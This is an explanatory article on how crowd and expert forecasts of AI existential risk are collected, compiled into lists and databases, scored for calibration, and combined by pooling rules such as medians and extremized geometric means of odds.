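# Crowd and expert forecasts about AI and existential risk: how they are collected, combined and used

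## What counts as a forecast about AI or human extinction?

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) or human extinction is an estimate of how likely a future event is or when it will happen. The event may be an advance in ability, such as machines doing every task as well as people, or a disaster, up to and including human extinction. Such forecasts come from AI researchers, company executives, users of forecasting websites, gamblers and, more recently, AI models. Survey organisations and websites combine the numbers into an average or median, which newspapers report as what "experts" or "forecasters" believe.

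Several of these numbers circulated in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, posted on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted the post at length. In the same month AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, published a survey with a median answer of 10%, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, summarises. The columnist Tim Harford reported in the *Financial Times* a figure of less than 5% by 2050 from a project that uses AI models as forecasters.

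All three numbers were taken as measures of the danger from AI, but they are answers to different questions. Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years. The AI Impacts question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, while the AI models estimated the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population. The numbers are also different kinds of statistic. Hubinger gave a lower bound, the AI Impacts figure is the median answer of a large group, and the third figure is the output of a set of AI models.

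### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has six parts: an event, a deadline, a probability (or a whole distribution), a forecaster, the date it was made, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came to insist on much of this after studying how vague expert predictions tend to be. Harford gives the invented example of a prediction that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis". It sounds authoritative, but nobody can mark it wrong, because the forecaster has not defined a currency crisis or said when "soon" ends. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, though Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

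It is easy to misreport a forecast's deadline. Hubinger's 10% forecast covers the ten years to September 2036. The bullet points at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* give it as a 10% chance "this decade", although the article underneath has the right wording. This may combine his forecast with a remark by Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, who had spoken of "the end of the decade". Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is a risk of about 1% a year, while 10% over the time left before the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

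People also drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more individual estimates besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% and named no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Nobody can work out Williams's overall estimate without knowing how likely he thinks that scenario is and how high he puts the risk otherwise. If he gave the scenario an even chance and put the risk otherwise at 10%, for example, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

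A forecast's date matters most when a field is changing quickly. AI Impacts collected its survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so readers who saw the survey's 10% next to Hubinger's estimate were comparing numbers made 21 months apart.

Who is asked can change the forecast more than any argument does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The mean among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 16.2%. The paper gives several possible reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend, the wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced for two years in between.

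Even the probability can be incomplete. Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, consistent with a private estimate of either 11% or 60%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is not his employer's estimate. Hubinger later said that the risk from today's models remains low.

### AGI, catastrophe and "doom"

The event needs the most care to define, because sources use the same terms differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a more demanding standard that requires unaided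 machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. The same person should therefore forecast an earlier date for AGI in the RAND sense than for HLMI.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI Impacts uses similar wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its questions, the Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

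The probability of an existential catastrophe can be higher or lower than that of a global catastrophe, because each category includes outcomes that the other excludes. Extinction counts as both. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild is only a global catastrophe, while a permanent takeover by machines that kills no one is only an existential one. Someone who thinks that takeover is the most likely bad outcome, and that it need not involve mass killing, can consistently give existential catastrophe the higher probability.

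The word "catastrophic" on its own can mean something much less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. A chart of the results in Scribner's article for the news site Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), shows dangerous AI capabilities with a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, which is not the same as a 21.5% chance of extinction.

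P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to a terrible outcome, often with neither the outcome nor the date defined. Scribner observes that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People may therefore give the same figure while expecting very different futures, or give very different figures only because they define "doom" differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

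### Dates and probabilities

Forecasts of AI ability are usually given as years, and forecasts of disaster as percentages. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the researchers' answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. This is a date forecast, because the probability is fixed and the answer is a year. "Less than 5% by 2050" is a probability forecast, because the year is fixed.

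A date forecast and a probability forecast are both points on the same curve, *F(t)*, the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. A date forecast gives the year at which *F(t)* = 50%, and a probability forecast gives the value of *F* for a fixed year, such as 2050. The AI models' forecasts in Harford's column are two points on such a curve for a global catastrophe caused by AI: below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. AI Impacts asks each researcher for three points on the curve for a milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

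A forecast of "50% by 2042" for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also gives a 50% chance that it arrives later or never, though people often read the forecast as "in 2042". It also doesn't give the probabilities for other years. Two forecasters could both reach 50% in 2042 while one puts 5% on HLMI by 2030 and the other puts 30%, and a government would want to prepare rather differently for the two.

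If an event may never happen, its cumulative probability levels off below 100%. A researcher who puts the total chance of extinction from AI at 10% can't give a year by which extinction from AI is 50% likely, which is why nobody publishes a median year of human extinction.

### Where the numbers come from

Six kinds of source produce nearly all the figures in circulation. Individual statements in interviews and posts are the easiest to quote but the hardest to compare. Scribner's list runs from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% to Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who gives no number and calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In one-off surveys, many people answer the same questions at one time. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*, but each round is best read as a separate snapshot.

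A repeated panel instead questions the same people several times, so that their early answers can be checked against what happened. The main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, calls it the best attempt its writers know of.

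On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers post probabilities on questions with written resolution criteria and can revise their forecasts at any time. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction". In betting markets, prices imply probabilities. When a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens trades at 12 cents, traders are acting roughly as if the chance were 12%.

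The newest kind of source is the ensemble of AI models. Harford's figures come from one of these, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock and covers losses of a thousand lives or more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10%.

### Median and mean

Most of these sources reduce many answers to one number, and when the answers are skewed, that number depends on the statistic chosen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an AI Impacts survey from October 2023. Of the researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered the general question on extinction or disempowerment, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Most answers were low, but a minority were very high. In Kauk's analysis, the middle 90% of answers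 ranged from 0% to 70%.

The same effect appears with five invented researchers who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 81 ÷ 5 = 16.2%. If the highest answer rises from 55% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.2% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the middle answer rises from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the mean rises only to 17.2%.

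Something like that second change seems to have happened in the real survey. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. A headline could defensibly report either that AI researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled or that it had barely changed. The doubling deserves some suspicion because people like to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at a popular value for years and then jump to the next one.

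According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. The median supports that statement about respondents, but not the claim that "researchers think the risk is 10%". In the chart Hanania discusses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers are at or below 1% and another quarter are at or above 25%, with some at 100%. Hanania interprets this as a field that "can't agree on anything", and no choice of average will fix that. Kauk's AI models, by contrast, gave answers so close together that the mean (10.2%) and the median (10.0%) are practically the same.

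### Calibration and the Brier score

A well-formed probability can still be worthless. The usual test is calibration, which means that over many forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test unless it is 0% or 100%. If everyone is still alive at the end of Hubinger's decade, that will not show that his ">10%" was wrong.

Calibration alone is also an easy standard to meet. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, five of which turn out "yes". Ann says 50% every time. Ben says 80% on five questions and 20% on the other five. Four of his 80% events happen, and so does one of his 20% events. Cleo leans the same way as Ben on every question but is always certain, so she says 100% where he says 80% and 0% where he says 20%.

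| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | Yes | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 100% on five, 0% on five | No | 0.20 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which events will happen. She could have given the same answers without reading the questions, as long as she knew that about half of the events would happen.

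The Brier score separates her from Ben. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the *N* questions, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Ben is off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Cleo gets the full penalty of 1 on each of her two misses and 0 on the rest, so her score is 0.20, which still beats Ann's. The score depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones as well as on calibration, so a badly calibrated forecaster who knows something about the questions can beat a calibrated one who does not.

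This rule, under which lower scores are better, rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. But the rule barely penalizes large relative errors at low probabilities, where most answers about extinction lie. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0115. The fivefold exaggeration adds only 0.0016, a difference that chance would hide in any record of ordinary length.

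All this requires questions with known answers. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main gaps in AGI forecasting. Because of that lack, we don't yet know how well calibrated most forecasts in this field are, including aggregates of thousands of answers.

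## How are lists and dashboards of forecasts put together?

Most readers see these forecasts in a collection and never see the original survey or interview. A compiler finds the numbers, chooses which to include and fits them into a spreadsheet, web page or chart. Few collections have room for every part of a complete forecast.

### Databases of risk estimates

The most careful collection is an academic literature review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020). It examines 67 published claims about how likely 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI, are to cause human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a comparable disaster. Beard, Rowe and Fox listed each estimate with the method and evidence behind it, then judged whether the method suited its purpose and how well the original researchers had applied it. They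 compiled the resulting database between 2017 and 2020, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge presents it on its website.

The review also graded the methods in general, from very low to high, on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use the method) and utility for policy and communication. One person's opinion gets "low/medium" for rigour and "very low" for uncertainty, while a survey average gets "medium" and "low". Structured exercises, in which experts exchange reasons and then revise their answers, score higher still but take more time and skill. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion given without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

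A method with a good grade can still produce a wrong number. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Some numbers have no traceable basis. Several publications cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate of existential risk, but Pisani never published it, and Beard and colleagues report that no version is available online. They also complain that researchers in the field still repeat poor estimates when better ones exist.

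In April 2020 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, put the Cambridge estimates into an open spreadsheet with others he had found, many of them in interviews, blog comments and web articles. Anyone can suggest an addition or a correction in a comment, and Aird decides what to copy in. He converts every estimate into a percentage, with the original wording in brackets, and groups the entries by broad topic. He warns that entries under one heading may have different deadlines, and that some concern extinction while others concern existential catastrophe in general. CSER still describes him as the curator, but the sheet was last updated on 1 May 2023, and Aird has invited anyone to replace it with a better version.

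Aird made it because people relied on too few numbers. He guessed that most of his readers had seen one estimate of extinction risk, from an informal 2008 survey of catastrophic-risk researchers whose median answer was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. He believed that this survey had influenced his own choice of career, and he expected a new book by the philosopher Toby Ord to take over the same role for another decade or so. People who know only one figure tend to stay close to it when they make their own guesses. If others then start from those guesses, a whole field can settle on a number without anyone adding evidence. Aird hoped that many different figures would pull readers in different directions and partly cancel out. He also thought that even rough percentages were probably more useful for decisions than words such as "plausible".

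He also gave reasons against the database. Forecasters have no past human extinctions to learn from, many of the estimates are quick guesses, and it is often hard to tell what the person was estimating. Most people who publish such estimates were already worried, so they are probably more pessimistic than average. There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead. A database could therefore give readers more estimates to rely on without improving the quality of those estimates.

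Which of these effects is stronger depends largely on whether the estimates are independent. Aird himself notes that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length with each other, which counts against his hope. Their errors may then all lie in the same direction, so that adding more estimates would not cancel them out.

His best protection against this was a second spreadsheet, which he linked before the full one. It lists the questions without the answers, so that readers can write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. This is sensible advice, but it is harder to follow now than in 2020, because most people interested in the subject have already seen someone else's estimate. The post that prompted Evan Hubinger to publish his ">10%", for example, had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks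 containment* (2026).

### Lists of P(doom)

The term P(doom) apparently began as forum shorthand, in a 2009 comment on the website LessWrong, among people who knew roughly what the others meant by it. Lists now present it to a general audience. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that ranks people from the most to the least worried. Each line has a name, a role and a percentage that links to its source, sometimes with a short note. The list has no columns for the event, the deadline or the date of the estimate. PauseAI acknowledges at the top of the page that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

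The ranking also mixes several kinds of number. It lists named individuals' estimates alongside survey results, such as the mean answer of 44 AI safety researchers in 2021 and a mean for AI engineers, which PauseAI labels as possibly flawed. For comparison, the same column includes familiar dangers such as Russian roulette, where the risk is about 17% (1 in 6) for one trigger pull and about 84% for ten if the player spins the cylinder each time. The roulette figures follow from the number of chambers in a revolver, while the figures around them are opinions, but the layout makes them look equally reliable.

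PauseAI has an interest in the result. The list includes its founder, Joep Meindertsma, and the page ends with an invitation to join. This is no reason to think the percentages are false, and readers can check them through the links. But a campaign has little reason to look for people in the field who are less worried.

Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has a similar table, which volunteers edit. It has a notes column for details such as a deadline or condition, and each figure needs a published source. The source requirement makes the figures easier to verify, but it also limits the table to people who have given a number to a journalist, a podcast host or an audience.

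### Dashboards, search tools and reviews

A hand-made list goes out of date as forecasts change. The AGI Timelines Dashboard avoids this by plotting forecasts from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the betting markets Manifold and Kalshi together, and updating as they change. Its weakness is that the platforms' questions cover different events, so merging them into one curve would not produce a forecast of any particular event. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about the middle of 2030, on a definition that included robotics. Manifold traders gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, on a looser definition without robots. Kalshi traders gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would *announce* AGI in 2025, which the company could do without having built it.

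Metaforecast, a search tool, is much broader. It gathers questions from many platforms, along with some of Aird's entries, into one database. Each forecast has the same fields: a title, a link, a description, a probability for each answer and a quality rating in stars.

Written reviews can explain forecasts in more detail than lists and dashboards. In 2023, the research group Epoch AI reviewed models and forecasts of transformative AI, and its staff rated how much they trusted each one. Benjamin Todd's 2025 review covers forecasts from the heads of AI companies, AI researchers, Metaculus users and two sets of superforecasters. He gives reasons to distrust all five groups. Company heads, for example, see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also want to raise money. He gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, although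 no group is reliable enough to settle the matter.

In the RAND review of April 2026, Sarma and colleagues compare surveys, markets and models based on computing power. They recommend that governments use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, but they don't endorse any forecast or scenario. Language models wrote most of the draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its survey figures were soon out of date. The newest large survey it could cite had a median year of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, and five months after the review AI Impacts published the one that implied 2042.

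### From "1 in 6" to 0.17

Ord's best-known estimate shows what happens to a forecast as it passes from one collection to the next. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He asked readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, since he meant them to show "the right order of magnitude". If that means within a factor of about three either way, his estimate was between 5% and 50%. The figure also allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future. He said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that his estimate would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on as it was.

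Aird's sheet lists Ord's estimate as "~17% (~1 in 6)", quotes his warning about precision, and notes that the estimate assumes a growing effort to reduce the risks. The entry is fair, but it isn't directly comparable with the estimates around it. Beard and colleagues generally assumed that the estimates in their review described business as usual, with people working on each risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. Ord's figure under that assumption is 1 in 3, twice as high, and Aird lists it on a separate sheet for conditional estimates.

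Metaforecast then copied the entry. The description field still has Ord's warning and Aird's note, so a person who opens the forecast can read both. The probability field has 0.17 for "yes" and 0.83 for "no". A program that sorts, charts or averages the forecasts will use only that field, where a rough indication of scale looks just like a market price. The entry has no field for the forecaster or the date of the estimate.

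Ord's figure came through this last step better than most. A data file from Metaforecast has these entries, among others:

| Forecast | As Aird recorded it | Metaforecast's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | ~17% (~1 in 6) | 0.17 |
| John Leslie: extinction within five centuries | At or above 30% | 0.3 |
| Metaculus users: no humans alive in 2100 | Median 1%, mean 8% | 0.08 |
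| Ben Garfinkel: existential catastrophe from AI within a century | ~0.1–1% | 0.055 |
| Jaan Tallinn: existential catastrophe this century | 33–50% | 41.5 |

Leslie's lower bound is stored as a point estimate. For the Metaculus question, the importer chose the mean, which is eight times the median, although the 19% from the 2008 survey in the same file is a median. The last two entries are plain mistakes. The middle of Garfinkel's range is 0.55%, so the stored 5.5% is ten times too high, and Tallinn's entry is a probability of 4,150%, with a negative probability for "no". Tallinn's entry does little harm because nobody would believe it, but Garfinkel's looks reasonable, and a reader who didn't open the description would have no reason to doubt it.

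Metaforecast presents one estimate of lost expected value as a probability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told AI Impacts that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and said he would give different numbers if asked again. Metaforecast lists this as a 1% chance of "yes" and includes his full disclaimer in the description.

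### Who gets in, and how often

People enter a P(doom) list because they said something quotable, which skews the list toward high numbers. In Scribner's Axios article, every person who gave a number gave at least 10%, or a range starting there. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, about half of the researchers answered below 10%. The famous people on these lists may know something that ordinary researchers don't, but nobody chose them for that reason.

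Beard and colleagues observe that people often accept one well-known person's judgement more readily than a collective judgement that includes it. They add that overconfidence and confirmation bias become bigger problems when a forecast has someone's name attached.

Lists of forecasts mostly leave out people who decline to give a number. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". That statement can't be placed in a ranking by percentage. PauseAI's list does include Yann LeCun, based on his remark that doom is less likely than an asteroid, and places him just above the yearly risk of a shark attack.

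The lists also mix old and new figures. In a copy from May 2026, PauseAI's list still had LeCun working at Meta and Lina Khan heading the US Federal Trade Commission, which she left in January 2025. The opinions may not have been rechecked either. The entry for Geoffrey Hinton notes that he "recently" called a good outcome "kinda 50-50" and had earlier mentioned 10%. Scribner reports that his more recent figure, given on CNN, was between 10% and 20%.

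Lists and dashboards can keep an old forecast even when the compiler knows of a newer one. Aird's entry for the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives 5%, with a note that Shah probably raised his estimate to about 9% in 2020. Metaforecast imported the 5%. Its copy of the Metaculus extinction question is fixed at the forecast of 3 July 2019, although Metaculus users could revise the original at any time.

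Some people's views are also counted more than once. One researcher appears in Aird's sheet with a range of 5–30%, and again with a 2014 interview in which he wavered between 33%, 40% and 50%. Aird notes that the researcher had either become more optimistic or never had a stable belief. Metaforecast lists these as two separate forecasts, of 17.5% and 40%, without naming him. Ord has at least six entries there, and his total of 1 in 6 already includes his 1 in 10 for AI and his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Another entry, which puts the AI risk at 0.05%, is a direct reply to Ord, so it is not independent of his book either.

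People who answered an anonymous survey can also appear in a list under their own names, and outsiders cannot identify the overlap. Surveys, markets and computing-power models are not fully separate either, because survey respondents follow the markets, traders read the surveys, and both groups have read the models. Sarma and colleagues treat the three methods as independent, and argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because all three show it. The agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than three independent results would be.

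### Amodei's 25%

A correctly copied number is no use if it is attached to the wrong event, and even careful compilers make this mistake. Beard and colleagues cite a paper for a 20% probability that humanity will not survive the next century. Aird checked the original wording and noted that the estimate seemed to be of global catastrophic risk, at 0.2% a year. That comes to about 18% over a century, which is close to 20%, but most global catastrophes would leave survivors.

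The best-documented case in the news began at a conference in September 2025, when an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his "p(doom)". He said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". He didn't mention extinction. The meaning began to change in the first report, where Axios told readers that p(doom) is specifically the probability that AI destroys humanity.

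Other outlets described Amodei's 25% differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean threats to the systems of society, badly misused AI and existential risks. Windows Central connected the figure with job losses, then described it as the chance of "AI dooming us all". A year later, Axios quoted Amodei correctly but presented his estimate as similar to Hubinger's estimate of extinction, in a list that began with Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction. Even a careful reader who compiles a list from that passage will record Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of extinction. Scribner, also writing in Axios that day, gave Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

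His 25% is unlikely to mean extinction alone. The two percentages add up to 100, so any future that doesn't go "really, really badly" has to count as going "really, really well". If the 25% covered only extinction, the good 75% would include a permanent dictatorship or a war that killed half of humanity. He must have meant something broader, or was simplifying the future into two outcomes for an audience.

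Amodei has since moved away from figures of this kind. In a September 2026 CNN interview, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he said that he "used to talk in that kind of way" because it was easy. He now prefers to describe two paths the industry could take. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path and could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. To include this view, a list would need a percentage for each path and the probability of the industry taking each, and he gave no exact figure for any of these.

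## How do many forecasts become one number?

Somebody has to choose a rule for combining forecasts, even when everyone answers the same question on the same day. Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Four common rules give combined forecasts of 13.2%, 5%, 3.5% and 0.7%, so the choice of rule can change the result by a factor of nearly twenty.

### Four rules, five forecasts

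The linear pool is the ordinary mean of the *n* probabilities:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{0.1+1+5+10+50}{5}\% = 13.2\%$$

For the median, sort the answers from lowest to highest and take the middle one (or the mean of the middle two, if *n* is even):

$$p_{\text{median}} = p_{\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)} = p_{(3)} = 5\%$$

The geometric mean of odds needs a change of scale first. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1/9 and 50% is odds of 1. Multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result *G* back into a probability:

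$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p_{\text{geo}} = \frac{G}{1+G}$$

The five forecasts give odds of *G* = 0.0358, which is a probability of 3.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, known as log odds, and converting back gives the same result. Log odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1, which multiplies the log odds by *d* and so pushes the aggregate away from 50%:

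$$p_{\text{ext}} = \frac{G^{d}}{1+G^{d}}$$

With *d* = 1.5, the pooled odds of 0.0358 become 0.0068, and the aggregate falls to 0.7%.

Leaving out one forecaster at a time shows how much each rule depends on the people at the ends:

| Rule | All five | Without the 0.1% | Without the 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 13.2% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Median | 5% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
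| The same, extremized (*d* = 1.5) | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The 50% answer contributes 10 of the linear pool's 13.2 percentage points. If the lowest forecaster said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pool would still round to 13.2%. The median is the 5% answer, and it would stay at 5% even if the two people above it both switched to 99%.

The 0.1% answer has the largest effect on the geometric mean of odds, and the 50% answer has almost as large an effect in the other direction. If the lowest forecaster says 0.01% instead, the aggregate drops from 3.5% to 2.2%. If that person says 0%, the aggregate is 0%, whatever the other four say. Extremizing exaggerates these effects. Removing the lowest forecaster multiplies the plain geometric mean by 2.3 and the extremized one by almost 4.

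### Are the extreme answers meant?

The geometric mean of odds makes sense if forecasters mean their extreme answers. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, because each requires evidence of about the same strength. If forecasts on that scale are as likely to be too high as too low, averaging the log odds cancels the errors. The linear pool barely changes when a forecast moves from 0.1% to 1%, even though that is a tenfold increase.

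But a person who types 0.1% into a survey may mean only "very unlikely". Adamczewski raises this objection in his reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey. He says the rule is advisable only if extreme predictions should be taken at face value, and that they may be overconfident. He couldn't apply it to the survey's date forecasts anyway, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the aggregate 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and if both appear, the result is undefined.

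One way to limit the effect of extreme answers is to cap them before pooling, such as by treating every answer below 1% as 1%. In the five-forecast example, that raises the geometric mean from 3.5% to 5.4%. A floor of 10% raises it to 14.7%, slightly above the linear pool. Adamczewski similarly found that, in the real data, the linear pool roughly matched a geometric mean with every answer capped at 10% and 90%. He calls that cap "quite extreme", since respondents were asked for the dates at which they reach 10% and 90%. He also rejects capping for headline results, because the choice of cap is subjective and hugely affects the answer.

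The median doesn't depend on how extreme the extreme answers are, so it suits large surveys, where some respondents misread the question or mistype the number. It also limits the error from missing answers. AI Impacts considers a worst case for its 2023 survey, in which the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The drawback is that most of the information in the answers has no effect on the median.

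### Why anyone would extremize

Extremizing makes the combined forecast more confident than the average forecaster, because forecasters may hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each now says 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Somebody who had seen both clues would multiply the odds by 3 twice and say 90%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 75%, but squaring the pooled odds gives the correct 90%.

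If both people read the same newspaper clue, the correct answer is 75% and extremizing is a mistake. In general, the right power is *n* for *n* forecasters who all start at 50% and have completely independent evidence, and 1 for forecasters who have identical evidence. For real groups, it is somewhere in between.

Ville Satopää and colleagues turned this into a simple logit model in 2014, which treats each forecaster's log odds as the correct log odds divided by a constant, plus random error. Averaging removes the error, and multiplying by the constant undoes the division. In the same year, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave a further reason, which applies mainly to the linear pool. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the mean towards 50%.

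The constant is usually chosen using questions that have already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules on such questions, though it pooled ten runs of an AI system instead of ten people's forecasts. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. The mean scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, so the choice between them barely mattered. The extremized geometric mean of odds did better, at 0.1085. It used a power of √3, or about 1.73, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed. Alur and colleagues also extremized human superforecasters' forecasts and found that the best power was 1.72.

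That is decent evidence for extremizing on ordinary questions, but hardly any for extremizing an estimate of extinction. The largest gains in the test came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Near 0%, where most estimates of extinction lie, extremizing barely changes the Brier score. Alur and colleagues also warn that extremizing makes a forecast worse when it starts on the wrong side of 50%.

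### What extremizing does to small probabilities

For small probabilities, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so raising the odds to the power of 1.5 shrinks the probability by a large factor. It turns 40% into 35%, but 1% into 0.1% and 0.1% into about 0.003%. A group of worried forecasters can therefore produce a reassuring aggregate, even if every one of them raised their estimate after looking at the evidence.

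Squaring the pooled odds can fail because it pushes the forecast away from 50% rather than away from the chance people started with. Suppose the two people with separate clues both start from a 1% chance. Each clue triples the odds, so each person now says 2.9%. Somebody with both clues would say 8.3%, which is the correct aggregate. Squaring the pooled odds instead gives 0.09%, below the 1% they started from.

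The push should therefore be away from what the forecasters believed before they saw their separate evidence, called the prior. If *L* is the average of the forecasters' log odds and *L*₀ is the log odds of the prior, the corrected rule is

$$L_{\text{ext}} = L_0 + d\,(L - L_0)$$

The usual formula sets *L*₀ = 0, which is a prior of 50%. With a prior of 1% and the same power of 1.5, the five forecasts combine to 6.3%, instead of the 0.7% they give with a prior of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden's theory extremizes away from the prior, so applying their √3 around 50% is a convenience for questions with no obvious prior.

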